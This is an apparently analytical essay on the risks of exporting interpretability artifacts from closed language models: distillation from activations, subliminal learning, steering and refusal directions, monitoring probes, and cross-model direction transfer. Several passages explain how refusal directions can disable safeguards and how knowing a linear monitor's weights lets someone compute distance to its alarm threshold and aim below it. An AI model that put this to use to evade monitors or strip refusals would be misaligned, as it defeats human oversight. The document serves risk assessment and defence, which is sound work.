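In the largest experiments, activations reduced the loss by less than a tenth as much as logits had. They did not consistently improve benchmark scores, and they reduced the loss mostly in settings where distillation from logits was working badly.

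Swift and Psounis got a larger gain, and their full method, which also matched the attention and MLP outputs, reached 0.4358. But that method also used a different formula for comparing probabilities, so the activations may not account for the whole gain. The advantage over ordinary training on text disappeared when they trained on 500 million tokens. Ordinary training then scored 0.4263, their full method 0.4264, and matching only the residual stream 0.4266.

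The biggest gains come from students built partly from the teacher's weights. Copied layers already use the teacher's coordinates, which makes the teacher's activations much easier to match. In *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed every weight matrix of the student by multiplying the teacher's matrices by trained ones. After 20 billion tokens of training, their 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 64.98 on a set of benchmarks, against 63.17 for a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens. This is very weak evidence that leaked activations would help someone train a copy, because the holder of an artifact has no teacher weights to start from.

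*DistillLens* (2026) avoids the coordinate problem in another way. It uses the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to middle-layer activations to get provisional token probabilities. These can be compared between the teacher and the student. Matching five layers this way raised the student's score by 3.56 points, to 21.12. Someone with a file of the teacher's middle-layer activations would also need its output matrix to do the same.

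Activations can't replace the other signals. When Han trained the 0.5-billion-parameter student on activations alone, its perplexity rose from 21 to over a million. The student's activations moved towards the teacher's, but its output matrix received no training and was still suited to the old activations. In a related experiment, Han replaced all of a model's layers with random ones and trained the new layers to reproduce the geometry of the original activations. The match was almost perfect by a measure that ignores rotations, yet the model could no longer predict text. Training on logits alone restored the model almost completely.

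All the students in the last column of the table had logits too, and none of these experiments tests text plus activations without logits, which is what many holders would have. A holder whose file contains the final states $g$ could fill that gap if the closed model wrote the accompanying text. Given $g_i$, the model draws the next token from $\mathrm{softmax}(Wg_i)$, so the holder can look for the matrix that makes the recorded tokens most likely:

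$$\hat W = \arg\max_{M}\sum_i \log \mathrm{softmax}(M g_i)[t_{i+1}].$$

With enough varied text sampled at temperature 1, $\hat W$ approaches $W$, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the probabilities. The holder could then compute the teacher's distribution for every token in the file. This follows from standard statistics, but rare tokens would require a lot of text, and nobody seems to have tried it on a large model.

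The choice of text matters as much as the choice of signal. Han's rebuilt model recovered only on the kinds of text used in the distillation. On other text, its perplexity was about 10,000 times the teacher's until Han added such text to the training data. Activations from a few thousand safety tests would therefore teach a student very little about, say, programming.

### Different architectures and tokenizers

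Someone copying a closed model will usually have a student with a different architecture. The matrix $R$ handles a difference in hidden dimension, and Swift and Psounis handle a difference in depth by matching the student's layers to evenly spaced teacher layers. But a wider gap between the two models may make the teacher harder to imitate. When Swift and Psounis replaced the 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter one, whose hidden dimension was twice the student's, their full method's score fell from 0.4358 to 0.4303.

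A different tokenizer causes more trouble. If the teacher treats "unbelievable" as one token and the student splits it into three, their probabilities refer to different choices and their activations belong to different positions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dealt with similar tokenizers by computing the logit loss only over the token numbers on which both agree. For activations, a copier could try an untested method: comparing only the positions where a token ends at the same character in both models, since each activation can draw on all the text up to that point. Distillation from text avoids the problem because the student can split the teacher's text with its own tokenizer.

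### Dictionaries, transcoders and labels

A dictionary without activations doesn't tell a student what to compute for any particular text. The holder could penalise the student whenever the SAE reconstructs its translated activations badly:

$$L_{\text{dict}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\|R\,h^S_i - \mathrm{SAE}(R\,h^S_i)\big\|^2.$$

But this loss would stay the same if the activations for a recipe and a legal contract were swapped, so it can push the student's activations into a plausible region without connecting any of them to the right text. The coordinates are also the teacher's own, so training would have to find the right rotation for $R$ with almost nothing to guide it.

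No published experiment seems to train a student on SAE features. The closest work, *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), uses SAEs to predict how much a narrower student must lose. From the features of the teacher, Pythia-410M, it estimates that a model would need between 1,065 and 1,186 dimensions to represent them properly, slightly more than the teacher's 1,024. An SAE dictionary might therefore help a copier choose the size of a student and save some trial runs.

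Feature activations exported for a large set of texts are nearly equivalent to the original activations and might make a better training signal. The set of active features doesn't depend on the rotation, so a student could learn to predict it through an extra output layer. Whether that would work better than $L_{\text{act}}$ is unknown.

Transcoders are more useful to a copier because they compute an output for any input vector. The holder could use a full set of them as the MLPs of a new model and train new embeddings, attention layers and an output matrix around them. The new parts would have to learn the closed model's coordinates, and the transcoders' errors would build up as they do in replacement models. A copier would probably do better to start from an open model with working attention, though an experiment could prove this wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that a transcoder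 no wider than the original MLP may just be an imperfect copy of it. If so, it would be more useful to a copier, even though it would be less useful for interpretability.

Labels could help someone training a copy decide what to ask the closed model. At ten tokens each, 34 million labels would total 340 million tokens, which is a substantial list of topics but a small training set. Unlike the model's answers, the labels don't demonstrate how to do anything.

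### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. Another copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open Qwen model.

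Their explanation relies on a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces its squared error against those outputs with a small step of size $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

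$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument does not apply to it.

Tang and colleagues show that subliminal learning doesn't require a shared initialisation, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), although sharing one helped greatly in one family of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students passed that test, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When only the starting weights were shared,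 the typical increase was 6 points. In OLMo models, however, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither.

Training on the teacher's full probabilities also seems to make a shared starting point less important. When students learned from those probabilities instead of from numbers, the bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer depended on the probabilities of animal names, which the student received even though the text contained no animal names.

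If the holder has an open-weight sibling of the closed model, it matters most whether the developer trained both from the same pretrained weights. If so, training the sibling on the closed model's text might pass on some of its dispositions along with its skills, and filtering the text would not reliably prevent that. Blank and colleagues offer indirect support. They tested whether steering one model towards a trait made it better at predicting text from another model with the same trait. It did between two OLMo siblings, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. A sibling of a different size can't share the closed model's starting weights, so the weaker results apply to it.

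All of this requires only the closed model's text, not an artifact. An artifact would probably help most with a same-sized sibling, because the two models' coordinates should still be similar and the artifact's holder might not need $R$. The subliminal learning experiments mostly concern animal preferences, so they are poor evidence about whether complicated skills would transfer in the same way.

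### Compared with text alone

Anyone who wants to copy a closed model can already buy text it generates. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An outside researcher estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Storing one 4,096-entry activation for each of 150 billion tokens would take about 1.2 petabytes, far more than any ordinary interpretability export.

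How much the text helped is uncertain. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that distillation clearly boosts Chinese models but can't steal an entire model, and that public information doesn't show how much it contributes. CNAS considers the threat serious but agrees that measuring the gain directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

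Published results suggest that adding activations to text distillation would make it only slightly more effective. Text distillation also lets the copier choose prompts and target particular skills, whereas an exported file covers only the inputs the researchers ran. The published results come from teacher models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a frontier model's activations could be more useful. Guigon and colleagues think activations may contain a signal that current methods fail to extract.

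For now, the text stored alongside the activations may be more useful than the activations to someone training a copy. CNAS reports that many US developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to prevent distillation, and that people trying to copy the models use prompt injections to extract it. If a researcher records a closed model's activations while it reasons and exports them with the tokens, anyone who has the export can read that reasoning directly.

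## What can a holder do with a probe or a steering vector?

A holder can do very little with a probe or a steering vector alone. A steering vector works only when someone adds it to a model's activations, which a text interface doesn't allow. Anyone with the weights can make a similar vector from a few dozen prompts. The risk from a steering vector therefore comes from intermediate kinds of access, where the holder can modify activations but doesn't have the weights. The risk from a probe depends mostly on whether the developer uses that probe to guard the deployed model.

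### Averaging and fitting

A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) pairs each prompt with two answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the residual stream at each type of answer. Raj used 204 to 900 prompts for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

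To make a linear probe, researchers label each activation $x_i$ with $y_i = 1$ or $0$ and usually fit a logistic regression. With $s$ as the sigmoid function and $p_i = s(w\cdot x_i + b)$, it minimises

$$L(w,b) = -\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to $w$ is $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, so each step of ordinary gradient descent adds a weighted sum of recorded activations to $w$.

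A probe and a steering vector for the same concept usually point in different directions. If the two classes of activations are normally distributed with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $C$, the best probe is $w = C^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, while the steering vector is $\mu_1-\mu_0$. The probe gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class, even if the model relies on them.

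That may be why good detectors can be poor controls. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, one of which adds a linear probe's weights to the activations. Its detailed results for Gemma 2 2B omit every method that improved the overall score by less than 0.1 on a two-point scale. They include the difference of means but not the linear probe, so an exported detector is probably a weak control.

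### What eight kilobytes disclose

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 8,192 bytes. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB, so a holder would need about two million such vectors to have as many bits as the weights.

The number of entries in the vector gives the model's hidden dimension, which narrows down the model without identifying it. Three of the four open models that Raj tested have 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, and those three come from two developers. The exporter normally has to name the layer too, since the vector is of little use without it. Raj found that steering worked best between 35% and 70% of the way through the models. If that holds for a closed model, a vector that works best at layer 20 suggests a model with roughly 30 to 58 layers.

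If the developer publishes a probe's accuracy, the holder also learns that the concept is linearly readable at that layer. The probe's weights alone don't show this, because any list of 4,096 numbers can be labeled a deception probe, whether or not it detects deception.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* finds that using a sparse autoencoder to break a steering vector into named features gives misleading results. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lies outside the range of inputs the autoencoder was built for. It can also point away from a feature, which the autoencoder can't represent because its feature activations are never negative. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, reconstructed refusal directions from sparse autoencoder features, typically with cosines of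 0.85 to 0.97. But they ran the autoencoder on the activations of individual prompts, which someone with only the vector doesn't have.

A steering vector can also reveal the examples used to make it, which matters if they came from patients or customers. Someone who has the weights and all but one of the $N$ examples can compute the differences for the known examples and subtract them from $N$ times the vector, which leaves the missing example's difference, up to rounding. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested an attacker who sees only text from the steered model. They planted one of two invented word pairs in the examples, and the attacker had to identify which one from 100 outputs. With Llama 2 7B, the attacker reported an absent pair as present in 4% of trials and missed a present one in 1.8%.

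As a defence, Goel and colleagues capped the length of each difference at 1 and added random noise to the average. The two error rates rose to 10% and 19%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 per entry, which over 4,096 entries gives a length of about 1.28, while the average can have a length of at most 1. Even so, the noisy vectors did about as well as ordinary ones on multiple-choice tests of behaviour. In free writing, four of seven scores were within 0.04 points of the unsteered model's on a ten-point scale, but for two other behaviours the noisy vectors had a larger effect than ordinary ones. Noise of this kind protects the examples but doesn't reliably make the vector harmless.

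### Who can use a steering vector

Steering requires write access to the model's activations. The table sets out what follows for different holders.

| What the holder can use | Can they apply the vector? | Does the exported copy help? |
|---|---|---|
| A text interface | No | Only as information |
| A service that accepts vectors and returns text | Yes | Yes, because they can't compute one |
| A service that also returns activations | Yes | Very little |
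| Stolen weights | Yes | Very little |
| An open-weight relative of the model | Only to the relative | It depends on how similar the two models are |

The "very little" entries are based on how few examples these vectors require. Joad and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each kind to compute a refusal direction. Yang and colleagues found that a difference-of-means vector keeps a relatively large share of its full effect when computed from only a few examples, while some learned methods need many more.

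People with only text access can prompt the model to behave differently instead of steering it. On Gemma 2 2B, a prompt raised the expression of a chosen concept by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered fluency by 0.01. Steering with the difference of means raised it by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. None of the activation-steering methods that Yang and colleagues tested had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. A steering vector therefore probably adds the most for behaviours that a model won't adopt on request.

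An exported vector matters most for hosted steering, at least for specific behaviours. Raj's vectors increased the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A customer who can submit vectors but can't read activations would have trouble finding an effective vector alone.

Keeping the refusal direction secret doesn't make a steering service safe, because other directions can also weaken a model's safeguards. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found this effect with random or apparently harmless directions, including through a public steering service. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors made for other purposes interfere with refusal and also make models refuse harmless requests more often. Access to steering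 is a larger risk than disclosure of the refusal direction, and it exists whether or not the developer has exported anything.

An operator might try to screen submitted vectors by measuring their overlap with a known refusal direction. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers disagree about whether that overlap predicts a vector's side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggests that the part of a vector that harms safety can be separated from the useful part, but finds that doing so reliably takes more than one known direction. An operator would still have to check what the steered model writes.

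Steering often makes the model worse at other tasks too. Raj chose steering strengths meant to keep losses on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points, then tested the same settings on mathematics problems, where accuracy fell by an average of 10 points. Some effects also disappeared outside multiple-choice tests. Vectors meant to increase refusal did not do so in free writing, where the average refusal score went from 2.62 to 2.51 on a four-point scale.

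Someone with an open-weight relative of the closed model can just as easily make a vector from that relative. The exported vector is then useful mainly as evidence of how closely the two models' coordinates match, though a single vector is only weak evidence. Whether a direction from one model works in another is an experimental question with its own literature.

### Refusal directions

Most of the worry about exported vectors concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in a range of open chat models. It reported that removing this one direction largely disabled refusal, and that adding it made models refuse harmless requests. If this direction fully accounted for refusal, an 8 KB vector would describe the main mechanism of a model's safety training.

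Joad and colleagues found a more complicated structure in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories covered hate speech or help with crimes, while others covered harmless requests, such as those that were too vague to answer or required abilities the model lacked. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

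When Joad and colleagues added the directions to Gemma's activations, however, the directions had similar effects. On a test set of 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it isn't human, another made it reply with short expressions of confusion, and others made it add moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

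Those figures come from strong steering, where the model refuses nearly everything and differences are hard to see. But Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at weaker strengths, and their sparse autoencoder analysis offers an explanation, which is that the categories share a core of refusal features and each adds some of its own. Removing directions distinguished the categories better than adding them did, because removing the safety direction left many refusals of other kinds in place.

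A narrow label on an exported refusal vector is unreliable, because a direction made from vague requests can push a model towards refusing everything. But the holder of one direction doesn't have the model's whole refusal mechanism, contrary to what the 2024 result alone would suggest.

A developer could also use such a direction defensively, to amplify refusal in the deployed model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open Microsoft model, using one refusal feature from a sparse autoencoder. The paper compares this method with a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering.

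| Measure | Unchanged model | Safety prompt | Moderate amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Strong amplification made the model refuse nearly all the unsafe requests, but it also cut the mathematics score by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the drop. The feature seems to be entangled with abilities that have no obvious connection to safety. The safety prompt increased refusals of single unsafe requests by less, but it did slightly better than strong amplification against attacks spread over several turns, and it barely reduced the model's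 abilities. These results come from one small model and don't show how much weakening the same feature would reduce its abilities.

### Probes that guard a model

A monitoring probe matters even without write access, because the developer already runs it on the closed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of such probes in Gemini. The probes use activations that the model already computes. They were about as accurate as language-model classifiers that read the text, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

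Even monitors larger than a single vector can be tiny. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 350,000 parameters, or 700 KB at 16 bits, for a model with 501 billion parameters. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

Suppose a linear monitor raises an alarm when $w\cdot h + b$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Someone who knows all three quantities and can see an activation $h$ can calculate how far it is from the boundary:

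$$\frac{w\cdot h + b - t}{\|w\|}.$$

The holder also knows that the monitor ignores changes in $h$ perpendicular to $w$, which span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. But a holder with only text access can't see $h$, so they can't use the formula to score a draft request or find which words would lower the score. A thief with the model's weights could do both, but their private copy would run without the monitor. The probe's weights therefore help most if the holder also has an interface that returns activations, or a related open model whose activations closely resemble the closed model's.

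No experiment in this literature measures how much a probe's weights would help an attacker. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their model and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough, though disclosing them could still make attacks more successful. Researchers could test this on an open model by giving one red team the probe's weights and another only its alarms, then comparing their success.

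The usual reply is that a developer can keep a probe's weights secret and replace the probe if they leak. This is a real advantage, since nobody can undo a leak of the model. Developers seem to treat probe weights much like a secret key. The designs of probes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are public, which allowed Alfano and colleagues to compare them. Even the design is informative, because Kramár and colleagues found that designs differ greatly in the kinds of input they miss.

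To replace a linear probe, the developer has to change the data, the layer or the design. Retraining on the same activations with a new random seed will normally give almost the same probe, because the logistic regression loss is convex and has no separate local minima. Nonlinear probes do vary with the seed. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each design and kept the one with the lowest validation error. A developer could keep several such versions in reserve, but probes trained on the same examples may miss the same inputs. Nobody seems to have tested whether an input that gets past one version also gets past the others.

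A second classifier helps only if it receives the requests that the probe gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to a language model. The combination was more accurate than either part alone. However, the language model never receives requests that the probe confidently scores low, and someone who knew the probe would aim for those scores. A developer who suspects that the probe has leaked could also send the language model a random sample of the requests that the probe passes, which might catch some of these attacks.

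## Does a direction taken from one model work in another?

A direction taken from one model usually works in another model of the same family, once a linear map has translated it into the second model's coordinates. Results are much less consistent across families. Nobody seems to have published a test that pairs a closed frontier model with a much smaller open one, the case that matters most for exported artifacts.

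If directions transfer, someone with a vector from a closed model can use it on an open model, where they control the activations. This is a modest gain, because they could usually make a similar vector for the open model from a few dozen prompts. Transfer from an open model to a closed one matters more, because someone could find a direction in the open model, translate it into the closed model's coordinates and apply it through a steering service, even if the developer had never exported a vector.

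### Fitting a map

Copying a direction's numbers from one model into another doesn't work, because each model has its own coordinates. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measures how well the axes of Pythia-160M line up with those of other models. The average score is 0.27, and randomly rotating one model's axes lowers it only to 0.25. The drop appears in all 12 pairs, so the axes aren't completely arbitrary, but they match far too weakly for copying to work.

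To translate a direction, researchers run the same texts through a source model $S$ and a target model $T$. They record the activations $h_{S,i}$ and $h_{T,i}$ for each token $i$, usually at similar relative depths, and look for a matrix $A$ and an offset $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|A h_{S,i} + p - h_{T,i}\|^2.$$

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels:

$$(A h_1 + p) - (A h_2 + p) = A(h_1 - h_2), \qquad v_T = A v_S.$$

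Probes follow a different rule, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. A probe $w_S$ turns an activation into a score, so to use it on the target one needs a reverse map, with matrix $B$ and offset $q$, that takes the target's activations back to the source:

$$w_S\cdot(B h_T + q) = (B^\top w_S)\cdot h_T + w_S\cdot q, \qquad w_T = B^\top w_S.$$

If the map is a pure rotation, $B^\top$ equals $A$ and the two rules agree. Otherwise, applying the steering rule to a probe gives the wrong vector.

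### What stored activations add

Fitting a map between a closed model's activations and an open model's requires activations from both on the same text. An outsider can run any text through the open model, so a file of the closed model's activations with their texts provides the rest of the data. The file can therefore make an exported vector usable on the open model when the vector alone would be useless there.

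The file can be small. As with recovering a weight matrix, plain least squares needs at least one more token than the source model has dimensions. If both models have 4,096 dimensions, that is about 34 MB of closed-model activations. Other fitting methods can work with less. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps using only the last token of each prompt from 1,030 conversations. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this would be about 8 MB per layer.

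The choice of text matters at least as much as the amount. Suppose the two models really are related by a linear map $M$, and the fit includes a ridge penalty of strength $\rho$ to keep $A$ small. Let $e_i$ be a direction along which the source's recorded activations vary with variance $\lambda_i$. Then

$$A e_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \rho}\, M e_i.$$

The map transfers high-variance directions almost perfectly and sends directions that the text never activates to zero. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) uses a similar result to build a score for how much of a tool the fitting data cover, which requires no labels from the target. In more than 16,000 runs across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, drawn from five families and ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the score tracked how much of the target's own effect the transferred tool reproduced.

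A developer who exports activations for a narrow set of texts therefore also limits which directions a holder can translate from an open model. But if the texts include clear examples of a behaviour and its opposite, the holder can compute a vector for the closed model directly, without a map. Translation helps most with behaviours that the texts cover without clear examples of both the behaviour and its opposite.

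A map could also help someone who has a monitoring probe but only text access to the closed model. They could use an open model's activations to predict the closed model's activations, then estimate the probe's score. Nobody seems to have tested this against a deployed monitor.

### Maps without paired activations

Models in one family often share a tokenizer, so the rows of their output matrices correspond to the same tokens. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 pairs of matching rows to fit a linear map from one model to another, then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle layers. Mapped vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models mostly had much the same effect on the 8-billion-parameter model as its own vectors. The tests used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including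 sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. Vectors that reduce toxic language also transferred between most sizes of GPT-2.

This works without any activations, but it requires the target's output matrix in its original coordinates. An attack on a closed model's logits recovers that matrix only up to a rotation at best, and the translated vector would be off by the same rotation. Exported final states and logits would together determine the matrix, including the rotation.

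Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and used no pairs. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole passage, between models. It is trained on about a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. It is trained to make translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones, to recover the original vector when a translation is reversed, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

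On text like the training data, the translated vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the true ones, and the correct match was the nearest of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of the 20 model pairs were easy, since the untranslated vectors were already nearest to their correct matches at least 99% of the time. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair.

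*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a linear map is enough to translate between two models' embeddings. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches clusters across the models by how similar each is to the others in its own model. It then fits a rotation and repeatedly improves it using nearest neighbours. It needs about 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million and runs on an ordinary processor.

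Neither paper tests the inner layers of a model that writes text. Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, whereas a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and must also help predict the next token. Jha and colleagues' conjecture covers only networks trained for the same objective. If unpaired translation did work on inner layers, removing the texts from an activation file would protect them much less, because anyone with the file could try to recover them through an open model. Testing whether it works would require only two open models and two separate collections of text.

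Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tried to predict the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B from those of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They report an error of about 114, but I don't think this supports their claim of strong evidence that the two dictionaries are linearly related.

If every decoder direction has length 1, as they usually do, the 16,384 directions together have a length of 128. Fitting them with 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave an error of about $128\sqrt{1-3584/16384} \approx 113$. The comparison also matched features by their position in the file, even though that position has no obvious meaning. Bello and colleagues' steering experiments are much better evidence.

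### Within a family

The easiest case is two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which may need no map between them. Blank and colleagues tested this on the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B. Steering vectors from Instruct reduced the prediction loss on trait-related text by 61.3% when Instruct had written the text and by 57.3% when Think had. If a developer releases an open model fine-tuned from a closed model's base weights, directions may therefore transfer between the two models almost unchanged.

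A direction from one model has to be mapped before it can be used in a model of a different size. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps each way between pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to activations mapped from Pythia 160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself.

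Steering gave more mixed results. The researchers took vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language and moved them between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others it barely worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.

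Bello and colleagues used a map fitted on ten million tokens to translate directions from the smaller of these two Gemma models to the larger. The translated directions made the larger model write in capitals, mention dogs or switch to French. On most tasks in a multiple-choice test suite, steering with a translated vector shifted the answers much as the larger model's own vector did. Refusal directions also transferred, although that test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bello and colleagues add the offset $p$ to the translated vector, which pushes the larger model by a fixed amount unrelated to the behaviour.

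Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear network to carry interventions between models. Oozeer's group also fitted its maps on the data that defined the behaviour, so its positive results are weaker evidence about maps fitted on general text.

*VERS* (2026) transferred a direction across the widest gap in model size. The direction came from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and makes reasoning models write less and express doubt less often. After translation, it worked in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, though the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model. A more complicated tool, a network that explains activations in words, transferred less well. When it was applied through a map to larger models, the vectors rebuilt from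 its explanations captured 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% in the original model.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show that steering can be uneven. They studied models that can call software tools and looked for a direction associated with unsafe calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood income. They fitted the maps only on harmless inputs. The table gives the percentage-point change in the rate of unsafe calls.

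| Source → target | Translated direction subtracted | Translated direction added | Target's own direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B → 14B | −7.65 | +3.62 | +7.38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | −35.15 | +27.50 | +76.82 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B → 27B | not applied | +76.01 | +0.88 |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable because Bonás and colleagues chose the strengths separately. A more serious doubt comes from a control experiment in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where a direction built from randomly shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.50 points, more than the translated direction did. Random directions changed it by at most 1.63 points. A direction built from shuffled labels is still a weighted sum of real activations, so it probably lies where activations vary a lot, and pushing strongly along it may change behaviour whatever the labels were. Some of the apparent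 transfer may have the same cause. The results also depend on which language model scores the responses, since the 35-point reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points with other judges.

### Between families

Differences in tokenizer, training data and architecture make it harder to translate a direction from one model to another. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored how strongly each attention head in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B tracks whether an answer is faithful to its context. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.10, and it rose to 0.31 after the best rotation, still lower than the correlation between related models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* cites earlier work in which directions translated between families often changed behaviour no more than random directions did.

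In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that the last layer is an exception. They matched tokens by where they end in the text, fitted a map from Qwen2.5 7B's final states to Llama 3 8B's, and used Llama's output matrix to turn the mapped states into words. The hybrid answered 70% of 100 general-knowledge questions correctly, the same as Qwen alone. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the hybrids' writing depended heavily on how similarly the two tokenizers split text.

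Accuracy was zero when the maps were fitted a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up. Gorbett and Jana conclude that only the last one or two layers are compatible, but this result is weak evidence about whether middle layers correspond. They decoded the translated state with the output matrix, apparently without running the target's remaining layers, and even a model's own middle-layer states often decode badly that way.

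Sudakov and colleagues tested all layers more directly, using 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each target layer from a mixture of source layers, with mixing weights that depend on the input. The target activation nearest to a translated one came from the same prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, compared with 69% to 76% when each target layer was predicted from a single source layer chosen by relative depth. MATCHA's advantage was largest between model families, and pairs involving Gemma gave the worst results overall.

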